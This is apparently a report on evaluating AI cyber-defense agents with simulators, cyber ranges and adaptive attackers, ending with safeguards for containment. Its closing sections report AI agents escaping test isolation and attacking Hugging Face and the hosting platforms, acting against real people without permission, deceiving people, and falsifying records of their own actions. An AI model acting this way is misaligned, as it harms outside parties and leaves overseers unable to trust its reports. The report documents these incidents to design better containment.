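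Failure to allow for change is the most common of the five and at least partly affects 36 of the 66 papers. These papers usually assume that other actors, such as the attacker, never change their behavior.

Two reviewers rated each paper separately and agreed on 81.5% of their ratings. They rated papers favorably when the evidence was ambiguous, so the counts are more likely too low than too high. However, only seven of the papers are about autonomous network defense. The rest cover subjects such as malware and software testing, so the percentages may not hold for defenders.

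### Advice from people who build simulators

Hicks and colleagues, who held a workshop for 25 experts from universities, companies and government in November 2025, divide the sim-to-real gap into two parts. The virtualization gap is the difference between the simulated network, users and attackers and the real ones. The modeling gap comes from how the designers turn network defense into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. Even a perfect copy of a company's network would leave the modeling gap. For example, the simulator might let the agent act only once a minute.

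For virtualization, they advise describing the real network and its needs first, building the smallest version that keeps the essential decisions, and checking it against real software before expanding it. Attackers should vary, behave partly at random, switch strategies and adapt. Simulated users should produce harmless but unusual activity that makes detection harder, preferably based on real logs, because otherwise the agent may learn a defense that blocks normal work.

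The group warns against "magic" observations, such as a list of compromised machines that no monitoring tool could supply. It recommends giving actions realistic durations and delays, and avoiding turn-taking where possible. Fixed-length episodes need justification, because some intruders wait months before they act, and an agent trained on short episodes can't learn to prepare for them. Rewards should be simple and tied to the purpose of the network. Evaluators should also measure which machines the attacker reaches and where the defender acts.

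This advice is expert judgment, and nobody has shown that simulators built this way produce defenders that transfer better. Four people, including McFadden and Hicks, worked on both this paper and the review of pitfalls, so the two are not independent. Still, the experiments with turn order, swapped machines and RandomMeander support much of the advice.

### What to vary before believing a score

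Before testing each change below, the evaluator should decide how large a loss in performance is acceptable. The evaluator should also run the do-nothing baseline and a handwritten rule under the same conditions. If every defender does worse, the change has made the problem harder, but if only the learned agent does worse, as happened with RandomMeander, it has probably learned something too specific to its training.

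- **Names and positions.** Reorder the machines in the observation without changing anything else. A lower score means the agent has memorized positions.
- **Software and routes.** Swap operating systems, add connections, and include some errors of the kind found in real inventories.
- **Network size.** *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) extended CAGE 2 to networks of 16 to 61 machines. A method that adjusted the reward during training collapsed on the larger ones, while a method that adjusted the trained agent's choices kept working.
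- **Attackers.** Include several that the developers have never seen, some of them clumsy. An attacker that learns is a harder test, and *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) describes how to train one for CAGE 2.
- **Timing.** Let the attacker move first, or twice in a row, and make some of the defender's actions slow.
- **Users.** Raise the rate of false alerts, add maintenance work, and run long periods without an attack.
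- **Observations.** Delay or drop some reports, and remove any information that the organization's own tools could not provide.
- **Penalties.** Charge for decoys, removals and other free actions, then see whether the ranking of agents changes.
- **Episode length.** Run the agent for much longer than it trained for.
- **Training runs.** Train the agent at least five times from scratch, the minimum that McFadden and colleagues recommend, and preferably 20.
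- **Real software.** Carry out a sample of the agent's actions on virtual machines, and compare the effects and the resulting alerts with the simulator's predictions.

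## Test on a cyber range running real software

A simulator includes only the effects its designers thought of. On a cyber range, the defender's commands go to real operating systems, where they can arrive late, fail, or break something unexpected. The attacker uses working exploits, and real monitoring tools raise the alerts. The range isn't connected to the production network, so the defender's mistakes don't interrupt anyone's work.

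Range trials are slow, though. Nyberg and colleagues ran 134 two-hour episodes, each after a half-hour wait for the network to settle, for a total of about 14 days of continuous running. At that pace, the 300 attacks needed to show a miss rate below 1% would take a month for one version of one agent. It therefore makes sense to test on a range only those agents that have already done well in replay and in a simulator.

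### How to run a range trial

The evaluator starts by copying the parts of the organization's network that matter to the test. Prinos and Brush needed only eight machines because they gave each one a purpose. They divided the Windows machines between two linked login systems, so that the attacker had to steal passwords to cross from one to the other. They also included a Linux machine to check that their software didn't try to apply Windows rules to it. The machines that collect the logs belong in a separate section of the network that neither the attacker nor the defender can reach.

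The range then needs simulated users, because an attack is easy to spot on a network with no other activity. On the Swedish range that Nyberg and colleagues used, scripts exchanged emails, opened files and visited internal websites on a schedule. A simulated administrator occasionally took control of other machines remotely, as an intruder might. Du and Kiekintveld used GHOSTS, a program from Carnegie Mellon University that imitates office workers. These simulated users worked in bursts with pauses between them, and their tasks failed when the defender isolated their machine. Each failure raised a false alarm and lowered the defender's score, which therefore reflected how much the defender disrupted normal work.

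The evaluator then installs the organization's monitoring software and runs the network without an attacker to measure false alerts. The Swedish team used Wazuh, with its standard rules and 586 more from a public collection. Windows background programs set off alerts even when no users were active. Each kind of attack step that the agents could detect had, on average, a 1.7% chance of being falsely reported in any 30-second period without users, and a 3.3% chance with them.

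Before each run, the evaluator restores a snapshot, a saved copy of every machine's state, so all defenders start from the same network. Running the defenders in random order keeps gradual changes in the range from favoring one of them. But a snapshot resets only what is inside the range. Microsoft Defender keeps its alerts and risk scores in Microsoft's cloud, so Prinos and Brush had to clear those separately. Before each experiment, their software also ran seven automatic checks for problems such as unreachable machines and expired logins, because a failed run could waste four hours.

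The test needs a separate log of the attacker's actions, stored where the defender can't read it and the attack can't alter it. The Swedish attack program, Lore, records each success and failure outside the test network. The evaluator can then work out which machines the attacker controlled, and when, without relying on the alerts the defender used.

Each scenario also needs runs without a defender. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), for example, tests language-model attackers with and without AI defenders. Undefended runs also expose faults in the range itself. For several rounds, Lore was barely working, and the Swedish team assumed that the defenders were blocking it. They discovered the problem only when they tried doing nothing and scored very well. After that, they began each day with an undefended attack to confirm that Lore could still succeed.

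### Learned agents and human operators on the same network

In September 2026, Nyberg and colleagues, from KTH Royal Institute of Technology and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, published a trial of learned response agents on a cyber range, larger than any other they could find. The network had 37 virtual machines and belonged to a fictional organization that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and stores salary records. The attacker, Lore, started on one server and had two hours, roughly the time it needed to reach its goals unopposed.

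Lore had two configurations, Guided and Exploratory. Guided skipped machines that were not on the quickest route to the payroll server. Exploratory chose its targets more randomly and had more kinds of attack, so it took over far more of the network.

Every 30 seconds, the defender could power off a machine, block its traffic to other parts of the network, or wait. An outside party had rated the machines from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and these ratings set the penalties. The defender lost 7 points at every step while Lore had administrator rights on the payroll server, 5 while that server was powered off, and 2.5 while its traffic was blocked. The defender had no command to power a machine back on or unblock its traffic, so wrongly powering off one office computer at the start would lose it 1,200 points by the end.

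The team compared four automated defenders. One did nothing, and another followed a handwritten rule that acted on any machine with a sign of attack. The other two were learned agents trained in a simulator and moved to the range without further training. One of these had trained on perfect reports of the attacker's actions, while the other had trained with a 1% rate of false reports and a 1% rate of missed ones.

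Five people experienced in log analysis also tried the task, using the same two commands. Three faced Guided and two faced Exploratory. The table shows average results with simulated users present. The return is the negative of the sum of damage and disruption, so closer to zero is better.

| Defender | Guided: damage | Guided: disruption | Guided: return | Exploratory: damage | Exploratory: disruption | Exploratory: return |
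|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | −2,883 | 10,875 | 0 | −10,875 |
| Handwritten rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | −9,525 | 2,050 | 10,107 | −12,157 |
| Learned, perfect reports | 1,435 | 11,770 | −13,205 | 1,815 | 12,456 | −14,270 |
| Learned, reports with errors | 1,655 | 4,157 | −5,812 | 3,032 | 5,565 | −8,597 |
| Humans | 2,141 | 815 | −2,956 | 1,806 | 1,069 | −2,875 |

The automated defenders' main weakness was disruption. Against Guided, the better learned agent allowed less damage than the humans but caused five times as much disruption. It cut damage by 1,228 points compared with doing nothing, but caused 4,157 points of disruption. The humans had by far the best return against Exploratory, and their return against Guided was almost as good as that of doing nothing.

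Simulated users accounted for much of the disruption. Without them, the better agent's disruption against Guided was only 1,541, and its return was −3,214. Adding users multiplied its disruption by 2.7 and left the damage almost unchanged. A trial without users would have made this agent look nearly as good as doing nothing, even though its total penalty with users was twice that of doing nothing.

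Training with errors cut disruption by more than half against both attackers, even though the rate of false reports in training, 1%, was lower than the rate on the range. An agent trained only on perfect reports doesn't learn that an alert can be false. Across all conditions, that agent acted on 15% of steps, compared with 6% for the one trained with errors. Adding errors to a simulator is easy, but the team could see how much they mattered only by testing on real software.

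The human results come from only five people. Of the three who faced Guided, one scored −2,372, which was better than doing nothing, and the others scored −2,999 and −3,497. The humans may also have had better information, because they read the original alerts on Wazuh's dashboard, while the agents received a simplified version that sorted alerts into 11 kinds of attack step. Some of the humans' advantage may therefore come from the dashboard rather than better judgment.

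Against Exploratory, the better agent's lead over doing nothing is also uncertain. Its returns varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4,745, because it let Lore into the office computers in some episodes. Each agent had about 30 episodes, split at random among four combinations of attacker and users, so this combination had about seven or eight. That puts the standard error of the agent's average return at about 1,700 points, so its lead of 2,278 could be due to chance.

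### How damaging attacks must be to justify the agent

The average damage and disruption also give the weight on damage at which an agent does exactly as well as doing nothing:

break-even weight = *D* / (*A*₀ − *A*)

As before, *D* is disruption, *A*₀ is the damage without the agent, and *A* is the damage with it. A weight of 1 leaves the study's penalties as they are. For the better learned agent against Guided with users present, the break-even weight is 4,157 / (2,883 − 1,655), or about 3.4. Damage would have to count more than about 3.4 times as much as it did in the study for this agent to be better than doing nothing.

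| Attacker and users | Learned agent, reports with errors | Handwritten rule | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided, no users | 1.25 | 1.9 | Not tested |
| Guided, users | 3.4 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| Exploratory, no users | 0.55 | 1.06 | Not tested |
| Exploratory, users | 0.71 | 1.15 | 0.12 |

A value below 1 means that the defender was already worth having at the study's own penalties. The better agent met that standard against Exploratory but not against Guided. Nyberg and colleagues estimate that attack costs would have to be roughly 30% higher for any agent to be viable against Guided. Their average costs support a figure near that only when no users are present. (Their formula for reweighting the costs contradicts their description of it, so the values above come directly from the average costs.)

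An organization doesn't know in advance which kind of attacker it will face. Under the study's penalties and with users present, the better agent scores 2,929 points worse than doing nothing in each Guided attack and 2,278 points better in each Exploratory one. It therefore needs at least 56% of attacks to be Exploratory to break even. The real threshold would be higher, because the trial included no days without attacks.

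However, the trial's rules exaggerate some of the disruption. In a real company, staff would reconnect a wrongly isolated machine within minutes or hours, but in the trial it stayed offline until the episode ended. An evaluator who repeats this trial should add commands for undoing each action and count the staff time they take. If the agent still needs a weight above 3, the organization would have to believe that it had seriously underestimated the harm from an intrusion.

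### Faults that only real software revealed

The Swedish team published a list of their mishaps, several of which would have been dangerous on a working network. In the first version of the blocking command, isolating a machine also stopped it from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer see what happened there. The team removed a command for deleting compromised accounts because Lore usually took over the main administrator account, and deleting that account broke the machine. Some commands never ran because Wazuh's queue was full, but the scoring counted them as successful.

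The simulated users' scripts originally let them turn computers on, so they kept restarting machines that the defender had shut down. The team disabled this feature to keep the experiment manageable. But real employees would also restart their computers, so an organization that plans to let an agent power off computers needs to know whether the agent can cope with that.

Two faults lasted through the whole evaluation. The server where Lore started had no monitoring software, so the defenders couldn't see what Lore did there or remove it. The software that translated alerts for the agents also never reported attackers' attempts to connect to other parts of the network. Both faults probably made the automated defenders' task harder.

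The team watched Lore and the simulated users on the test network for a week before deciding which alerts the agents should receive, which probably also made the test easier. The agents were trained elsewhere, but the translation was fitted to the attacker and network in the test. An evaluator can avoid this by finalizing the translation before testing with an attack program that the developers haven't run.

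### When the security product makes its own decisions

Many organizations already have a security product that responds to attacks automatically, so a trial of a new agent often tests two defenders at once. Prinos and Brush had this problem in their June 2026 study of Microsoft Defender. Their employer makes NodeZero, the attacker in the study, so they have a commercial interest in showing that defenses need this kind of testing. But their main finding rests largely on counts from Defender's own records.

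They ran 20 penetration tests in four pairs of trials. Each pair began with one attack on the laboratory before any rules were added. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Cisco's small security model Foundation-Sec-8B, then worked separately from that starting point. Each model chose Defender rules to turn on, NodeZero attacked again, and the model saw the results before choosing more rules. These rounds added 16 attacks to the four initial ones.

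Those 16 attacks led to 4,758 recorded blocks. Only 51 came from rules the models had chosen. Defender's automatic response made the other 4,707, or 99%, mainly by restricting accounts it classified as compromised. The automatic response made most of the blocks in seven of the eight trials. In the remaining trial, five of the seven blocks came from the model's rules.

In one trial, Foundation-Sec-8B's only decision was to leave a protection switched off. Defender still made 926 blocks in the attack that followed. If the researchers had credited the model with those blocks, it would have received an excellent score even though it had done nothing to cause them.

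Defender's behavior also changed from one attack to the next. Containment events rose 8.9-fold over two days, even though the settings were unchanged. Alerts left over from earlier attacks may explain part of this rise, because the researchers began fully clearing them between runs only after the second pair of trials. But leftover alerts are unlikely to explain all of it, because containment events still rose from 71 to 924 after that change, in the trial where Foundation-Sec-8B added nothing.

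Defender's log did not reliably show when blocks happened. No block by either of the two main rules appeared within a minute of a matching attack, and the typical gap was between 8 and 24 minutes. The rules may have acted sooner than the log shows, because Defender limits how often it reports them. The attacker's log helped identify blocked attacks. It showed 15 attacks in which NodeZero had delivered a program but something had stopped it from running, and Defender's records contained a matching block for 13 of them.

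An evaluator can separate the effects of the new agent and Defender's own automation by running the same attacks with each alone, both together, and neither. The combined result matters most if the organization will use both. Running the agent alone shows what it contributes, but is a weak guide to its performance in deployment because Defender uses full automation by default. Since Defender can change within days, it's safer to alternate the four arrangements than to finish one before starting the next.

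### The same attack in a different log format

A range usually has one monitoring system, and an agent can come to depend on that system's log format. In *ARENA*, Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect with a small test that needed no live range. They wrote 11 events and converted them into three log formats. Five events were stages of a ransomware attack, three were unrelated activity, and three were legitimate work that resembled the attack.

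The three versions of the attack differed only in format. Two of the formats, from the products Elastic and Splunk, keep the details of a program and its network connection in one record. The third, from the monitoring tool osquery, puts them in separate rows that share an identification number.

A simple rule-based agent detected all five attack stages in every format, for a detection score of 1.00. With the Elastic and Splunk formats, it also named the responsible program every time. With osquery, it named the program for only three of the five stages, so its attribution score fell to 0.60. It still detected the attacker's move to another machine and the connection to the attacker's server, but could not tell which program was responsible. A second version of the agent, which matched rows by their identification number, had an attribution score of 1.00.

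Measuring only detection would have hidden this failure. An agent that only raises alerts could still be useful with an attribution score of 0.60, because an analyst can look for the responsible program, but an agent that stops programs automatically might stop the wrong one or be unable to act.

Barbieri and colleagues also tried a language model, Claude Opus 4.8. It scored perfectly with the first two formats, but with osquery it found only one stage of five, so its detection and attribution scores both fell to 0.20. This shows that a capable language model can fail at a format change that a few lines of code could handle. A single run on 11 events is weak evidence of how often this would happen, and the researchers don't present it as a ranking of models.

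Before any range trial, the evaluator can convert a sample of recorded attacks into the format the organization uses and check whether the agent still identifies the right machine and program. This test takes little effort, and it is essential if the range can't use the organization's own monitoring software.

### Training on the range itself

The Swedish agents trained in a simulator and ran against real software only in the test. Du and Kiekintveld trained their agent, FOE-Dreamer, directly on the eight-machine network from the example intrusion. The paper's title refers to "operational networks", but the term here means an emulated network with real software, scripted attackers and simulated users, and no working organization took part.

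FOE-Dreamer trained for three days on eight copies of the network at once. Each episode took about eight minutes, which limited training to at most 4,300 episodes, or 430,000 decisions. Researchers often use millions in simulators. FOE-Dreamer makes up for the shortage by learning to predict how the network will respond and practicing mostly on those predictions. It separates the effects of its own actions from ordinary user activity and estimates what the attacker will do next.

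The researchers trained each learned agent five times and combined damage and disruption into a single score, with zero as the best result. Rainbow, a standard reinforcement-learning method, had the same training time.

| Defender | Avoidant attacker | Enticed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| Rainbow | −102 | −76 |
| Handwritten rule | −138 | −88 |
| Random actions | −152 | −242 |
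| Does nothing | −178 | −285 |

FOE-Dreamer's loss was about half of Rainbow's, but the comparison wasn't entirely even because FOE-Dreamer also learned from a log of the attacker's actions during training, which Rainbow didn't receive. A simpler version without that log or the separation of user activity scored −78 and −58, so a little under half of the improvement over Rainbow doesn't depend on either feature.

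Doing nothing came last in Du and Kiekintveld's study, but on the Swedish range it beat every automated defender against the Guided attacker. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different attackers, actions and penalties. They show how much an agent's rating can depend on the penalties for damage and disruption. Du and Kiekintveld report damage and disruption as one number, so readers can't calculate a break-even weight as they can for the Swedish trial.

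Running real software also affected what the agent learned. Isolating a machine took less than a second, while rebooting one took two to six seconds, and the agent came to prefer isolation when the two were otherwise equally good. That preference is sensible on this network but could be wrong where isolation is slower or blocks something important.

FOE-Dreamer was trained and tested on the same layout against the same two attackers. The results show that an agent can learn a useful defense from a few days of practice on real software, but not how it would handle a third attacker. Du and Kiekintveld leave moving it to a production network for future work. Learning by trial and error there would be much riskier, since the agent's first choices are nearly random.

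### What the ranges leave out

Simulated users are the weakest part of these trials. They follow schedules and probability rules, don't call the help desk, and don't work around a blocked connection. On the eight-machine network, their scripts also sometimes fell out of step when one virtual machine ran slowly, so the same users produced different activity on different copies of the network. An evaluator can check the scripts by comparing the number and types of alerts they cause with those on the organization's real network during a quiet week. If the range produces far fewer alerts, its disruption figures are probably too low.

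The networks are also small. In the earlier range trials of learned response agents that Nyberg and colleagues found, every network had fewer than ten machines. Their own network had 37, but a large company has thousands, and many alerts arrive at once. Their agents could take only one action every 30 seconds, which might be too slow on a larger network even if every decision were correct.

Each study used essentially one network layout. The Swedish team randomly removed some of three machines before each episode and found no significant effect on the results, but none of the three was on Guided's route. Removing those machines is a much easier test than moving the payroll server or adding a new department. The agents' design lets them accept networks of different sizes without retraining, but they may not defend those networks well. Testing on a second layout the developers have never seen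 would give better evidence than running more episodes on the first.

Language models may also behave differently if they recognize a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that in a majority of runs, most models considered whether the internet services they were using were simulated.

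## Use an attacker that learns, and keep it contained

Most of the attackers in the trials so far were fixed. A defender can score well against a fixed attacker just by learning its habits. If a script always approaches one server by one route, a defender that guards only that route will stop every attack, but a real intruder who finds the route closed will try another. A harder test is to freeze the defender and train an attacker to beat it.

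### A trained attacker against two strong defenders

Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos of Vanderbilt University did this in October 2026, in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*. They used CAGE 2, the simulated factory network, and two defenders that do well on it. One, CardiffUni, won the challenge. The other was a version of KEEP, which uses a neural network designed to cope with different network layouts.

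They measured attacker success as the share of time steps in which the attacker achieved its final goal of disrupting the operational server. The challenge's two scripted attackers, BLine and Meander, each scored zero against both defenders.

Potteiger and colleagues then trained new attackers against each frozen defender by reinforcement learning. They kept the best attacker from four training runs of 1.25 million steps each. The attacker earned points for getting from the users' machines to a server, getting from there to the operational server, and keeping that server disrupted. It also received a signal showing which of these stages it had reached.

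With the network and the attacker's actions unchanged, the trained attacker disrupted the server in 66% of time steps against CardiffUni but never against KEEP. The scripts had shown no difference between these two defenders. KEEP still scored worse against the trained attacker (−42.1) than against BLine (−14.9) or Meander (−16.8).

The researchers next added two abilities that neither script had. One floods a machine's services with traffic, and the other is a stealthier break-in that routine monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. They trained attackers for each combination, and later retrained KEEP against them. The table shows attacker success over 1,000 episodes.

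| New abilities | CardiffUni | KEEP | KEEP after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Flooding | 61% | 43% | 0% |
| Stealthier break-ins | 72% | 71% | 8% |
| Both | 67% | 63% | 0% |

These figures measure the defender's weakness but do not predict losses. The attacker practiced against a defender that never changed, and for far longer than an intruder could practice on a company's live network without anyone noticing. But an intruder could buy the same security product and practice on a private copy.

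### The worst case, and why a search understates it

A defender's worst case is its expected cost against the attacker that does it the most harm:

*W*(π) = max *J*(π, λ), over all attackers λ in Λ

Here π is the defender's policy, *J* is the joint cost of damage and disruption, λ is an attacker's rule for choosing actions, and Λ is the set of attackers the evaluator considers possible. The evaluator has to specify what belongs in Λ, including the actions an attacker can take, what it knows at the start and how long it has. These choices can greatly change the results. In KEEP, adding one ability to the attackers in Λ raised their success rate from zero to 43% or 71%.

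A search can't try every attacker in Λ, so the highest cost it finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum. A successful attack proves that the defender has a weakness, but the defender may still be weak if the search fails. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the same argument about tests of AI systems in general, since a system that completes a task may be able to do more.

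The bound can be very loose. Potteiger and colleagues also trained attackers with a reward based on the simulator's own penalties, without points for each stage. This plainer search reached only 3% against CardiffUni on the unchanged network, compared with 66% for the search that gave points for each stage. An evaluator who had used only the plainer search would probably have passed CardiffUni. With flooding available, the plainer search found nothing against KEEP, while the better one reached 43%.

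Even the better search underestimated how well an attacker with both new abilities could do against KEEP. Such an attacker can ignore the flooding, so its best possible result is at least as high as that of an attacker with stealth alone. But the best attacker found against KEEP reached 63% with both abilities and, in one variant of the method, 73% with stealth alone. KEEP's worst case with both abilities is therefore at least 73%. The extra options probably made the search harder, and the reward encouraged the attacker to flood three machines before doing anything else.

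Because the result depends on the search, the evaluator should report how long the search ran and how many attackers it tried. Each defender, including the handwritten rule, needs its own search with the same budget. Reusing an attacker trained against one defender will usually make the others look stronger than they are. The best attacker from several training runs may also have scored well partly by luck, so the evaluator should score it again on new episodes.

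None of these attackers received a reward for provoking the defender into needless restorations, so the search did little to favor attackers that use the defender to disrupt its own network. If *J* includes disruption, the attacker should be rewarded for causing it.

### What retraining proves about the next attacker

Potteiger and colleagues retrained KEEP against a mixture of the new attacker and the two scripts. The success rate of attackers with the new abilities fell from 43–71% to 0–8%. In most cases, KEEP performed only modestly worse against the scripts after retraining, although its score against BLine fell from −14.9 to −24.9 in the version retrained against stealthier break-ins. They did not retrain CardiffUni, because the way it switches between policies doesn't fit their method.

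This shows that KEEP could learn to stop the attacks the search had found, but it is little evidence that KEEP would stop a new attacker. Each retrained version faced only the two scripts and the attacker it had trained against. By then that attacker was fixed too, so a good score against it can mean as little as a good score against BLine. Nobody searched for the retrained KEEP's own worst-case attacker.

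The next step is to run a fresh search against the retrained defender, with at least the original budget. If the new attacker reaches 60%, retraining has only moved the weak spot. If several searches using different methods find little, testers can be more confident in the defender, though how confident still depends on how good those methods are.

Swapping the attackers would be a check that takes fewer resources. For example, the version of KEEP that trained against flooding could face the stealthy attacker. If it did no better than the original KEEP, it had learned to stop only the attacker it trained against.

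Another option is to train attacker and defender in turns. The defender may lose its ability to stop old attackers as it learns to stop new ones, so the evaluator should keep every successful attacker and run all of them against each new version of the defender. It also helps to withhold some attackers from the developers, because an attacker is no longer an independent test once the defender has trained against it.

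### Language-model attackers on real software

Training an attacker over a million practice steps is impractical on a cyber range, where a single reset can take a minute. A language model is a more practical adaptive attacker for real software because it can change its plan during an intrusion without any training. It normally starts each run with no information about the defender. Letting it keep notes from earlier runs would make the test harder and more like an attack by a persistent intruder.

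*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, from April 2026, measures what happens when language models both attack and defend. Its authors work for Alias Robotics, a security company, and CYBER RANGES, which sells the kind of range used, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker throughout. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model meant to run on an organization's own computers.

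On the two networks in the top four rows of the table, the attacker succeeds by capturing flags, which are pieces of data planted on the machines as proof of a break-in. On the other two networks, it succeeds by taking full control of machines.

| Network and defense | No defender | Opus 4.6 defends | alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, defender on one of them | 6 of 6 flags | 4 | 4 |
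| 6 machines, defender in charge of all | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines, defender on one of them | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 | 18 to 20 |
| 30 machines, defender in charge of all | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines | 6 | 11 |
| Two linked organizations | 16 machines | 0 | 0 |

On the 30-machine network, the defenders got their zeros by blocking traffic until every server was unreachable. The study counts flags and captured machines but not disruption. Under a score that combined both, that defense might have done worse than no defense at all.

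The study also reports 33% success for a defender in a run where the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags, as many as with no defender. The 33% consists of ten flags that the attacker never reached in either case, so subtracting the no-defender baseline would have given a score of zero.

On the company network and the two linked organizations, the defender had administrator passwords, a description of the network and a 30-minute head start. Each defender had only one run on each network, four in total. When Opus 4.6 defended the company network, the attacker captured 6 machines instead of 11, and the attack lasted about twelve hours instead of four. The 11 comes from the attacker's better of two undefended runs. In the other, it also captured 6, partly because some workstations crashed. With only one defended run, we can't tell how much of the difference was chance.

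Opus 4.6 still lost that run. It changed the staff passwords but left factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker read the new staff passwords in that system's logs. The evaluator should therefore let the attacker target the defender's own records and tools as well.

The smaller defender did worse, although it noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6. It started 66 agents in parallel and removed an old infection, but changed no passwords. Four hours in, one of its agents tightened the login settings on its own machine without first setting up another way in, which locked the whole defense out for the rest of the exercise. The attacker compromised 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. It had already stolen the network's passwords at one hour and 44 minutes, so the lockout was not the main cause. But the lockout does show that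 an agent can disable itself with an ordinary security command, so staff on a live network would need a separate way in.

On the two linked organizations, alias2-mini scored a perfect zero largely by luck. It put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the organizations' firewalls, and watched a part of the network that the attacker never reached. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts, already in place before the trial, stopped the attack. With no defender present, the attacker had needed about 48 hours over several sessions to capture everything, but the researchers ended both defended runs within seven hours, once the attacker had stalled. A fair comparison would give both conditions the same time and repeat each one.

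### How strong the test attacker has to be

AI attackers improved quickly during 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges to measure how well AI models can attack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

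AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a route for an attacker to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, the fastest in about five hours (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

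Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to alerts. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and one of the Windows protections was off because it didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. A faulty router setting gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. So the result shows what these models can do to a network when no one responds to alerts, but it doesn't show how they would do against a good defender.

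The result means that a defender's record against last spring's attacker is already out of date. The evaluator should use the strongest attacker available, record which model it was, and repeat the test when a much stronger one appears. The attacker's budget also matters, because an attacker that runs out of money after an hour may make any defender look good. In its April tests, AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

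At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, the 300 attacks needed to show a miss rate below 1% would total roughly $50,000, which a large company could afford. Running them one after another would take about 190 days, so the evaluator would need many copies of the range.

A strong attacker can be hard to get. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models often refuse many defenders' requests for help with security work. In August, OpenAI began offering vetted cyber defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. It is a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, so an AI defender that withstands it has not faced the strongest attackers. If a model refuses to attack, the evaluator should record a missing run, not a successful defense.

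An attacker can also be good at breaking in without being good at avoiding detection. Irregular, a security company, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the company's easier attack tasks on real products, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that tested evasion, the models scored 52% and 51%. The attackers in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* were told to be stealthy but made thousands of noisy login attempts, which the researchers think probably made the defenders look better at detection than they were. Evaluators should therefore add a slow, quiet attacker, either a script or a human tester.

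### When a test attacker leaves the test

The attackers that Potteiger and colleagues trained couldn't do any harm outside their simulator, but an attacker that can compromise real software might also compromise the systems around the range.

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had made contact with one another, although OpenAI meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Some recognized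 that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway.

The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated were false in places, though only in small ways. These figures are approximate because the investigators spent only six days on site, were missing a small part of the activity, and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading.

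Government evaluators have had the same problem. AISI disclosed on August 4 that agents in one of its security tests had acted against real people and organizations without permission. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, identifies the models as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and reports that they tried to deceive people. In October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

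Smaller escapes are probably more common. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, attackers that could not reach their targets attacked the platform hosting the range and the defender's machine instead. One attacker shared a computer with the defender, read the defender's instructions, and used the administrator passwords in them. The researchers responded partly by telling attackers what was out of bounds, which an attacker can ignore. They also moved the two sides to separate machines, which improved containment.

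### Safeguards before the first run

A range owner needs at least five safeguards, and none of them should depend on the attacker's cooperation.

- **No route outside.** The range should have no connection to the internet or the office network. If the attacker's model runs on a vendor's servers, the program that contacts the vendor belongs outside the range, with a single monitored channel for commands and results. The owner should load any necessary software in advance and give each run its own copy of shared services, so that agents in different runs cannot reach one another.
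- **No real credentials.** Every password, key and customer record in the range should be invented and work nowhere else. A copy of a production machine often contains stored passwords, so the owner has to remove them before the copy goes in. The key that pays for the attacker's model is a real credential too, and must stay outside.
- **Independent monitoring.** Sensors outside the range should record its traffic, out of reach of both sides. The agents' own transcripts are useful for understanding what they tried, but the falsified ones at OpenAI show that they can't be the only evidence.
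- **A stop switch.** One action should cut the network, pause every machine and end access to the model. It should also work automatically if the sensors see traffic heading outside, if monitoring fails, or if the run exceeds its time limit. The owner should rehearse it and time it.
- **A named person in charge.** This person can stop the test without asking anyone, and knows whom to call if it reaches an outside organization. Runs like those on Zero Energy can last all night, so somebody with the same authority has to take over when the first person goes home.

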